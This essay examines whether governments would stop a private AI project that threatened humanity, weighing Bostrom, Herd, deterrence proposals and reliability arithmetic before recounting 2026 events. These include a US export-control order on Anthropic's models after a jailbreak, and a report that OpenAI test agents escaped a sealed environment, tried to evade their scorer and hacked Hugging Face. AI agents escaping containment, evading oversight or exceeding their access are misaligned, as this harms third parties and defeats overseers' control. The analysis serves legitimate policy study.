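# Would governments stop a private project that threatened everyone? The claim that states would intervene, and the evidence for it

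## What is claimed and who has claimed it

Governments often stop private activity that they consider dangerous. Inspectors close unsafe factories, regulators pull harmful drugs from sale, and police raid flats where people are making bombs. Many people who write about dangerous technology extend this pattern to the worst case, assuming that if a company or a small group were building something that could kill everyone, a government that understood the danger would stop it by whatever means it took. The assumption comes up most often in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), because private companies do much of the most advanced work there and some researchers think the technology could lead to human extinction.

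The assumption contains two claims. The first is that a state would use whatever force was needed to stop a private project that it judged an existential threat. The second is that a government would shut down its own project if that project were an existential threat. The first claim covers only cases in which the state has judged the project a threat, so a government that never notices a dangerous project, or thinks it harmless, does not count against it. The second claim applies whatever the government believes, so a government that ran a deadly project in the sincere belief that it was safe would refute it.

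An existential threat is something that could kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A threat to one state's survival is not necessarily existential in this sense, since an invasion can end a state and leave humanity much as it was. A private project is work run by a company, group or individual rather than a state, even if a state funds it or buys from it. This includes work by a software company with defence contracts or by a sect with a laboratory.

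"Whatever force was needed" covers a wide range of acts:

- **Inspection.** Officials demand access to premises, records or systems.
- **Order.** A minister, regulator or court tells the project to stop, pause or change its work, on pain of fines or prison.
- **Seizure.** The state takes possession of equipment, data, buildings or the whole company. Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or direct control of a private project, belongs here.
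- **Armed attack.** Police or soldiers shut the project down by force, or a foreign state bombs or sabotages it.

A government would not have done what the first claim predicts if it issued an order and did nothing more when the project refused, or if it seized the project and continued the same dangerous work itself.

### Why the claims seem plausible

The claim that states would intervene draws much of its appeal from what a state is. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the modern state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a given territory. Other institutions and individuals may use force only as far as the state permits. On this view, a company with lawyers and security guards cannot hold out for long against its own government, which has the police and the army.

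People sometimes infer more from Weber's definition than it supports. It concerns what a state is able and entitled to do, and Weber wrote in the same lecture that force is neither the normal nor the only means a state uses. The monopoly on legitimate force also applies only within the state's territory. Weber held that organised rule needs a staff that obeys and control of the material means of administration, so a decision to use force still depends on officials to carry it out.

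The claim is also plausible because states want to survive, and a project that could kill everyone would kill their leaders and citizens too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which analyses competition between countries over AI, explicitly assumes that states are rational actors that put survival first. If so, a government that recognised an existential threat on its own soil would have the strongest possible reason to end it, and the power to do so. The same reasoning would apply to a project the government ran itself.

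### The companies in question

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds some of the most capable AI systems of its time. It makes a model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well, which takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Only large data centres have the power, cooling and wiring for this, and the developer needs more data centres to run the finished model for its users.

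The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that AI has moved from an academic niche to being central to many of the biggest companies, and that yearly investment is in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Work on that scale would be easier for a government to stop because it is hard to hide and sits in buildings that a state can enter. But intervention would also be harder because very rich companies have strong reasons to defend the work.

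Whether such a project will stay so visible is disputed. An article in *Persuasion* magazine argued that governments could monitor and enforce an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large industrial process. A reader commented that this was naive, because what matters is finding the right learning algorithm, and the computing power needed is about what today's data centres hold, or less. Even by that estimate, the project would for now need something like a data centre. The objection would be stronger only if the same computing power could later fit into smaller buildings.

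### Bostrom's forecast

The best-known version of the first claim for AI is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the period in which an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far above it. He thinks governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to takeoff, because of the security implications. He suggests that a powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest. It might destroy a project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

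All this depends on somebody in government seeing the takeoff coming. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was near. If prestigious scientists commonly came to believe that there was a substantial chance of superintelligence arriving soon, he thought the major agencies would probably start to monitor the groups and individuals doing relevant research. Governments could then promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress. If the political elite also became persuaded that the risk was serious, it might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. Bostrom puts no date on any of this, and whether scientists have since come to hold that belief is a separate question.

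In Bostrom's forecast of nationalisation, the government steps in because a project is about to succeed, and presumably wants it to continue. The first claim needs governments to prohibit the project instead, and Bostrom says only that they "might" do so out of fear of the risk. His book therefore gives firmer support to the idea that states would take over a dangerous AI project than to the idea that they would end it.

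He also saw several ways for the sequence to break down. Preventing all work everywhere is harder than watching the few best-funded projects, and AI research, as he described it in 2014, required only a personal computer. A secret project could pose as ordinary software development. The subject might become taboo for officials because it was associated with hype or with some discredited figure, and industry might lobby to protect a profitable business. Bostrom did not rule out a total intelligence failure. Even good intelligence might not persuade leaders to act. To get the American atomic bomb project started, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt was still sceptical when the project had reached its full size. At a summit in Dubai four years after the book, Bostrom said that superintelligence could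 extinguish the human race but that governments could do little at that point to control it, according to TradeArabia's *Bostrom* (2018).

Other writers of the period made stronger claims. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik (2013) thought that unless the militaries of powerful countries were very naive, they would not let private AI research continue indefinitely, and that the US military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook. He thought this might not happen if an AI system improved so suddenly that nobody saw it coming, or if the developers stayed underground long enough or moved to a country where no one could take them over. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he thought a company that became economically dominant through AI was much more likely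 to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources.

### Doubts

In a 2010 paper that Tomasik quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the US military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that the government would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This was an informal conversation, and cadets do not make national policy. But it bears directly on the first claim, because the participants took the danger as given and still expected their government to let the work go on.

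In a June 2023 blog post, *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan criticised Bostrom's forecast on different grounds. He found "political naïveté" in it, above all in the assumption that technology firms do not already have close ties to the national security apparatus. The post is mostly a long quotation from the book, and Carrigan does not discuss how such ties would affect the forecast. They might support the first claim, since a government that works with a company every day is more likely to know what it is building, but they might equally weaken it, since that government would also be a customer with a stake in the product. The charge of naivety is also somewhat too strong, because Carrigan's extract ends before Bostrom's pages on lobbying, taboo and intelligence failure.

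In *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?*, Ozzie Gooen (2021) observed that governments appeared to be doing very little about companies that were openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He wrote that success might let a company hack into weapons systems, dominate vital parts of the economy or block its rivals. The authorities would investigate a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal, but they treated AGI companies like any other promising technology business. Gooen did not think the obscurity of the idea could explain this, since Bostrom's book had been a bestseller.

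Gooen's readers gave three main answers: the companies were absurdly overconfident, governments were incompetent, or AGI would arrive gradually and leave no single company dominant. Gooen granted that most of the world was deeply sceptical of AGI. He only partly accepted that governments were incompetent, because their inattention can end quickly, particularly in the United States. He thought it very uncertain whether AGI would arrive gradually. Most commenters on the forum Hacker News said the companies were overconfident and called AGI a pipe dream.

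An exchange under the post makes that answer more convincing. One commenter compared AGI with other ambitious private plans that governments also seemed to ignore, such as settling Mars or replacing state currencies with cryptocurrency. Another replied that governments do take cryptocurrency seriously where it involves tax evasion, investor protection and illicit payments, and ignore only the possibility that it will replace the dollar, because they do not believe that will happen. If officials treated AI companies the same way, they were calm in 2021 because they did not believe the companies would build AGI, and their calm tells us little about what they would do once they did believe it. Gooen called his post quick and uncertain and said he was no expert on government. He wrote it almost a year before ChatGPT brought AI to the general public.

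### Herd's case that governments will want control

By March 2025 the question had shifted to whether governments would act in time. Seth Herd (2025) asked this in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, taking it as likely that they would want control. He had put the core of the case in an earlier short post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He wrote there that governments do not need to build AGI to control it, because they still have a monopoly on force.

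The longer version begins with governments' intense concern for national security, since AGI could shift the balance of power between countries more than almost any earlier invention. Herd expects national security officials to grasp this before elected politicians do, and to alert them. He notes that governments moved to control nuclear weapons, missile technology and cryptography once they saw what these could do. By his own account, control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and that of missiles moderately, but failed with cryptography. The failure with cryptography should worry anyone who relies on the argument, because an AI model is also software that people can copy.

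Herd thinks outright nationalisation is too clumsy to be realistic, at least if AGI comes soon. He imagines instead that a couple of officials would visit each leading company, explain that their bosses would like to follow its progress, and add that they hope the matter never has to become official. The government could fall back on laws on the export of military technology, which he considers broad enough that a company would be foolish to fight it in court. In a crisis, he expects governments to write new laws or do as they please. The legal part of his argument is the weakest, since he says he is "not remotely expert in government or law" and his list of applicable statutes came from two chatbots.

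He also says that his own field, AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), is divided. He has talked to many people in it who are certain that government will not intervene in time to matter, and to others who are just as certain that it will. The certainty on both sides suggests that neither has much evidence.

Herd predicts that governments would take control of AGI for the sake of power. He thinks they are unlikely to address the risk of extinction out of moral duty. A government that acted as he expects would keep AGI from everyone else and pursue it itself rather than shut it down.

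### What people infer from the claims

In *AGI and World Government*, the research organisation Forethought considers a private company less likely than a single government or an international consortium to become a de facto world government by building AGI. It reasons that the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force once its growing strength becomes clear. This argument concerns a company seizing power, and is less reassuring about an accident in which the developer loses control of its system before anyone outside has noticed a problem. Forethought also writes that nobody can rule out a very fast rise in AI ability, and such a rise would leave the government little time to step in.

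Others conclude from the first claim that, if states act once convinced, people concerned about safety should try to convince them. Herd suggests that publicising the reasons for government control may be one of the few things worried people can do now. But he distinguishes telling officials that AGI is powerful from telling them that it could escape human control, and a government that absorbed only the first message might speed up development. A friend of Tomasik's raised the same worry about talk of an AI arms race. Tomasik thought the risk was small, partly because popular films had already spread the basic idea, and he hoped that governments that understood the problem might impose moratoria on private development.

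Some writers fear the state's intervention itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. They draw this conclusion from the same assumptions that might tempt the United States to race, including that states put survival first. So a government that reasoned well would hold back, much as the second claim predicts. Tomasik expected less of governments, and wrote that they might well botch the development of AI by not realising the risks.

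## The argument, premise by premise

The first claim combines several predictions, because a state has to succeed at six separate things to stop a dangerous private project.

1. Finding out. The state learns that the project exists, and learns enough about the work to see what could go wrong. This is false if the project stays hidden. It is also false if officials know the company well but have no idea what its newest system can do.
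2. Judging. The people with the power to act conclude that the project is an existential threat. They may instead disbelieve the warning, fail to agree, or take the danger for an ordinary one such as fraud or lost jobs.
3. Choosing. The state decides to end the work. The premise fails if it would rather take the project over, tolerate it, or keep it going to compete with a foreign one.
4. Authority. The state has the legal power to stop the project, or takes that power. A court that blocked the order, and a government that obeyed the court, would make this false.
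5. Means. The state has the people, equipment and access to carry out its decision. It lacks them if the project sits in a country it cannot reach, or if its own officers refuse to go in.
6. Timing and reach. The stop comes before the harm, reaches every copy and lasts. It fails if somebody has already copied the model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up an AI model, which anyone with enough computers can run), or if another team starts again a year later.

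The closest thing to this list in the literature concerns deterrence between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the United States and China should each deter the other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its projects, an arrangement it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out seven conditions that such a threat would have to meet. They include a red line that the other side can monitor, and a credible capability and will to attack when a rival crosses it. Monitoring, capability and will correspond to finding out, means and choosing. Deterrence also requires the builder to weigh the consequences and back down, but a government that closes a company by force doesn't depend on the builder's decision.

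The essay is most sceptical about the red line. AI systems improve broadly and in small steps, so no single moment clearly calls for action. Developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a model can improve considerably after its main training ends. A government dealing with a company on its own soil has an easier task than a foreign spy agency, since it can send inspectors and demand records. But the inspectors would still be examining a system whose developers do not fully know what it can do.

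The essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can go back to a saved version of the model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that progress comes partly from better algorithms and hardware, which attacks on particular projects would not slow. A government that physically occupied a data centre would have far more control than a saboteur, but it would still need several facts that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda also from MIRI, lists as open questions. These include how many AI chips nobody could quickly locate, how likely an adversary is to steal model weights, and whether the companies' foreign subsidiaries would obstruct an American shutdown.

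### If the state is already convinced

The first claim is nearly true by definition once senior officials have concluded that a company's project will kill everyone if it continues. No profit or military advantage could make up for that, so a government that wants to survive will use its monopoly on force to stop the project, and will change or ignore any law that stands in the way.

Securitisation theory, a school of international relations, makes the definition explicit. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarises the theory as holding that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody successfully frames it as an existential threat requiring extraordinary measures. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that the framing succeeds only if an audience, such as the public or a legislature, accepts it and tolerates the extraordinary response. Under this theory, a state that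 has accepted a threat as existential has already accepted emergency action against it.

This protects the claim from counterexamples but makes it hard to test. If a government said it believed the danger and let the work continue, a defender could always reply that it had not really believed. We therefore need evidence of the government's beliefs that is independent of its later actions, such as private minutes, classified estimates or testimony from people who were in the room.

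The definition ensures that a convinced government would choose to stop the project, and that it would have the authority to the extent that a state can take authority it lacks, but the government could still act too late. Conviction also comes in degrees, and an official who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty may consider that grave and still weigh it against the downsides of acting. The cadets and staff at West Point who told David Chalmers that their government would let advanced AI go ahead were discussing risks of this kind. A nearly certain government would almost automatically choose to stop the project, but whether a worried and unsure one would do so is an open question.

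Most of the doubt about the first claim is therefore about whether a state would find out about the project and judge it to be a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's forecast does not remove this doubt, because it depends on what rivals believe. They write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". People may be slow to believe this about a familiar product. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that people who use commercial AI every day have concrete impressions of it, which compete with abstract accounts of the threat. Many of the warnings also come from interested parties. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI, while sounding the alarm, appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the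 alarm on AI safety* (2026). Officials therefore have some reason to question the companies' motives when they warn that the technology they sell could end the world.

Conditional reliability is how often a state stops a project once it has judged the project an existential threat. Overall reliability is how often a state stops a project that really is an existential threat, whether or not the state recognizes the threat. People who say that of course a government would step in are usually thinking of conditional reliability, but anyone deciding how much to rely on governments needs to know their overall reliability.

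### The arithmetic

The overall chance that the state stops the project is roughly the product of the chances of the six steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each step has a 0.9 chance, the overall chance is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 0.53. If each has a 0.8 chance, it is 0.26. Conditional reliability leaves out the steps of finding out and judging, so it is the product of the other four chances.

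| Chance of each step | Conditional reliability | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 throughout | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 throughout | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.98 throughout | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 for finding out and for judging, 0.99 for the rest | 0.96 | 0.24 |

Nobody has measured any of these chances, and the figures only show how the steps combine. The state in the bottom row almost never fails once it is convinced, yet it misses three out of four dangerous projects. To reach an overall reliability of 0.9, a state would need about a 0.98 chance of success at every step.

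Multiplying the six numbers can also make the outlook seem too bleak. A person who fills them in one at a time may forget that each assumes the earlier steps succeeded. A government that has uncovered a secret project and accepted a frightening conclusion about it has shown that it is alert, so the numbers for the later steps should probably be higher. Some routes to the same result also skip steps. A regulator might close a laboratory over unpaid taxes or unsafe wiring without suspecting that the work could kill everyone, and that would still count towards overall reliability.

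The chance of success also depends on how many projects the state must stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 30 November 2026 that the leading American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. If that is right, closing one company would delay the threat by a few months unless the state closed the others as well. If the state had to stop five projects, with an independent 0.53 chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all five would be 0.53 to the fifth power, or about 4%.

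The assumption of independence is much too strong for five companies in one country. A president who becomes convinced that one frontier AI developer is about to cause a catastrophe will probably scrutinize the other four, and a law that permits one closure will usually permit the rest. Judging, choosing, authority and means might each succeed for all five projects or for none, while finding out and acting in time remain separate for each company. With a 0.9 chance of success at every step, the chance of stopping all five would then rise to about 23%. If all six steps were shared in this way, it would rise to 53%, the same as for a single project.

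Shared causes also make it more likely that the state stops none of the projects. If the five stops are independent, the chance of that is about 2%. If they all depend on whether one government believes in the danger, the chance is 47%, because a government that doesn't believe in it will leave all five alone. Foreign projects restore some independence, since the Chinese government might well be calm while the US government was alarmed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the United States might manage a short pause on its own if its lead were large enough, but says that with a small lead or none the pause would have to include China.

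### Misses and false alarms

A state can make two kinds of error about a project. It can fail to stop a dangerous one (a miss), or stop one that was not dangerous in the way it supposed (a false alarm). Governments have to act on incomplete evidence, so they must decide, openly or by habit, how much evidence is enough.

A worked example from lie detection shows the trade-off most clearly. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. The example assumes that the test is more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. The examiners can fail people on weak evidence or require strong evidence.

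| Evidence needed to fail someone | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strong | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The test is equally accurate in both rows, and only the threshold differs. As the National Research Council points out, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error always increases the other. A state that acts on weaker evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and it could eliminate misses by closing every laboratory in the country. High overall reliability therefore means little unless we also know how many harmless projects the state stopped.

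The test performs badly in this example mainly because spies are rare. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who fail the same test are guilty. Among the 10,000 employees, at least 95% of those who fail are innocent. A government searching all of biology for the one group making a pandemic weapon faces an extreme form of this problem.

Frontier AI is different because only a handful of companies develop it, so even a government that suspected all of them could raise only a handful of false alarms. But each one would be extremely expensive. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Closing such a company by mistake would hurt a great many people who could complain.

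Officials may also have reasons of their own to risk ignoring a true warning rather than acting on a false one. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* argues that a policymaker who acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong visibly loses political capital or gains a reputation for crying wolf. Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a study of intelligence failures, blames the psychology of leaders more than analysts' failure to spot the relevant facts. Both accounts suggest that states have more trouble judging warnings and choosing how to respond than finding out about threats, at least in the kinds of crisis that intelligence agencies watch for.

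A government that has underestimated one threat may act on weaker evidence the next time. American officials underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. A presidential commission found that this error, together with Saddam Hussein's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s, influenced how they assessed his regime over the next dozen years, the Sun Journal reported in 2005. The United States invaded in 2003, and investigators then found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. The comparison is imperfect, because Iraq's programme belonged to a state and threatened other states rather than all of humanity.

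Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. When the evidence is poor, a government can still start with a mild step. The National Research Council advised agencies that used the polygraph to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, never as sufficient grounds for dismissal. Similarly, a government could send inspectors to a suspect project before sending soldiers, if there is time.

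### The premises when the project is the government's own

Several of the six premises are easier to meet for the second claim. The government already knows the project exists, although very few people in government may know about a secret programme. The government rarely needs new legal authority to stop its own work, and it hardly needs force because cutting off the money will often be enough.

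Judging the danger becomes harder, because the officials who must decide whether the project could kill everyone are likely to be those who proposed it, funded it and promised results. The National Research Council found a mild version of this problem in lie detection, where agencies that relied on the polygraph were also responsible for studying it. The council recommended that a substantial part of the research go to bodies with no operational responsibility for detecting deception and no commitment to any one technique. A secret weapons programme may have no such body to assess it.

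Secrecy also limits who can object. Outside scientists, journalists and courts cannot question a project they have never heard of, which leaves only insiders, who have careers to protect. The commission on Iraq found no evidence that policymakers had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it found that analysts worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism. The Department of Energy had relevant expertise, yet it supported the official judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme without being ordered to. According to the Arms Control Association, one of the department's analysts told the commission that it had done so because it "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict that judgement.

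Choosing to stop is harder as well, because governments tend to start dangerous programmes out of fear of another government. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, wrote his dissertation on what he called the recurrent failure of states to take extraordinary action for the survival of humanity. His cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. The abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, attributes the failures to rivalry between great powers, which fear each other more than the common threat. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, likewise find that no attempt to have nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a threat to all humanity has succeeded so far. These findings count heavily against the second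 claim but less against the first, because a government can close one company without its rivals' consent, though it may still fear what they will do next.

Finally, no higher authority can make a government stop its own project. If a company underestimates the danger of its project, the state may see it more clearly and intervene, but only other states can check a government that makes the same mistake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on rival states to do this through sabotage, but it is just as uncertain whether a rival would find out about the project and become alarmed. *Refining MAIM* adds that their proposal relies on the threat of sabotage to secure inspections, yet a state needs inspections to know when to make the threat. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would be left with only the threat of missile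 strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

The first claim is hard to dispute because it is nearly true by definition. That does not support the second claim, which does not depend on what the government believes. Only overall reliability matters there, and it depends heavily on how well an interested party judges its own work.

### What past cases can show

No state has yet faced a private project that it agreed was an existential threat, so every historical case is an analogy, and each tests some premises better than others. Terrorist groups hide and fight back, so they test whether states can find out about a threat and whether they have the means to stop it. They are weak evidence on whether states would choose to stop it, since few governments want a terrorist group on their own soil to succeed, whereas many would like a share in a successful AI company. An air strike on another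 country's reactor tests whether a state has the means to act and can do so in time, but the attacker has usually been convinced of the danger for years. Cases where governments closed their own weapons programmes bear on the second claim, though most of those weapons threatened enemies or bystanders rather than everyone.

The most informative cases are also missing from the record. If a government had ever missed a project that went on to kill everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. Historians would therefore find no such disasters whether states were very good at preventing them or had merely been lucky. In another paper, Sears applied a similar thought to the absence of visible alien civilisations, suggesting that intelligent species may gain the ability to destroy themselves before they build political structures to prevent it. That is speculation, but if it were true, any surviving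 species would find its own record misleadingly reassuring.

The evidence on smaller dangers has a related problem. The National Research Council concluded that field studies of the polygraph very probably overstate its accuracy, partly because of which cases they include, and it noted that nobody knows the true number of spies, since some are never caught. Secrecy can also hide successes. A government that quietly talks a laboratory out of an experiment, or arrests a plotter before he has bought anything, may leave no public trace of having done so.

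Disasters that kill hundreds or thousands leave survivors to count them, so the record of governments failing to prevent them is more trustworthy than the record for existential disasters. It is uncertain how well that record predicts what governments would do about a threat to everyone. They would presumably try harder to stop it, but they would have less experience with this kind of threat and probably no similar disaster in the past as evidence that it was real.

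## What the US government did about frontier AI in 2026

In June 2026 a US government order led a frontier AI developer to withdraw its two newest models from every customer. No other government action in 2026 came as close to what the first claim predicts. The order was binding and took effect immediately, and the company obeyed it but insisted it was a mistake. However, the order restricted only who could use the models. The company could keep building them, and the government lifted the order after 18 days.

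### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different protections. According to *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, because it was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be dangerous if misused. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and divert risky requests to a weaker model.

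Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. According to unnamed sources who spoke to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos model because of the risk cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

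On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both models under an export control, a legal restriction on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners, at home or abroad. Foreign nationals needed a licence to use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that it had received the directive at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

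Anthropic objected to the order. It said that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

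Anthropic gave a fuller defence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had given the Amazon researchers' task to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight of the other models that Anthropic lists, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced that demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

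On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models, to share what it learned about misuse, and to set aside computing power for government testing.

### The government's side of the story

Commerce has never published the letter. Just Security, a legal affairs site, noted after the order that the government had not made the order, its reason or its legal basis public, and in October Perez still described the directive as unpublished. Some of its content leaked through people who had seen it. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* named the export-control statute that Lutnick relied on. Bullock (2026), who had read the letter, said in *BIS’s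 legal theory for ordering Anthropic to shut down Fable access* that it was mostly legalese. That fits Anthropic's complaint that Commerce had not explained its national security concern.

Members of Congress also had to ask about the order. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to Commerce that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The closest thing to an official account came later, when Kessler, a Commerce official, took questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. According to S&P Global, he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report on Jassy's role.

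Several independent accounts therefore support the licence requirement and the worldwide withdrawal, but the other details are less certain. Only Anthropic has described the evidence that officials gave it, which it says was verbal. Only Anthropic has reported the tests showing that weaker models could do the same, and it ran those tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

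Anthropic wrote that the government had lifted the controls, while S&P Global described a partial reversal. Both can be right, because everyone regained access to Fable 5, but only an approved set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, with further access still under discussion.

Anthropic's tests, if sound, show that Fable 5 was no more dangerous in this respect than products already on the market, but they do not quite prove that the order was a false alarm. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about every frontier model, and a government that shared his worry might see the success of eight other models as a reason to restrict those too. Anthropic's better argument is that the task was defensive work that security staff do every day. Outsiders cannot judge whether officials had an answer to that argument without knowing the government's reasons.

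### The delay of GPT-5.6

The administration had issued an order to Anthropic, but it only asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, over cybersecurity concerns. By 26 June OpenAI was staggering the release, and by 9 July it had put the model on general sale. Perez, relying on reports in The Guardian, writes that OpenAI complied under protest.

The government had no power to enforce this request. Perez attributes its leverage to voluntary testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. Still, OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a competitor's best product off the market in an evening. The GPT-5.6 delay is close to the informal pressure that Seth Herd predicted, although the government asked only for a later release and did not try to direct the work.

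### Larger events and milder responses

Much more serious events happened over the summer, and most involved AI agents. An agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some safeguards turned down. It meant to isolate about 1,200 of them from one another inside a sealed test environment. By Perez's account, the agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board, broke out to the open internet and looked for ways to get around the automated scorer grading them. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face's security team and software detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

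No government helped stop the attack, and there is no public record of one ordering OpenAI to halt its work afterwards. The demand for restraint came from inside the industry. Perez reports that 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public call that month for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that the companies coordinate checkpoints as their models improved. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

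In another incident, in June, an OpenAI agent allegedly got into non-public data belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded with a forensic inquiry into whether other government systems were affected, which suggests that Australia did not yet know how far the agent had gone. Australia also had fewer ways to intervene than Washington, because the company and its computers were on the other side of the Pacific.

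The New York Times found that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. In mid-October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies, patch their systems and prevent a repetition, MeriTalk (2026) reported. He did not mention a halt to testing, and gave the incident as a reason to consider requiring AI companies to report such events.

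OpenAI itself imposed the pauses that did occur. In August the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Ruiz reported in *Did OpenAI lose control?* that the company paused again in September after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

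These pauses make the government's record harder to interpret. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so OpenAI's pause is not evidence that a state would have forced it to stop. But a government has little reason to order a halt that a company has already announced. Officials may have been unwilling to act or decided that they did not need to.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

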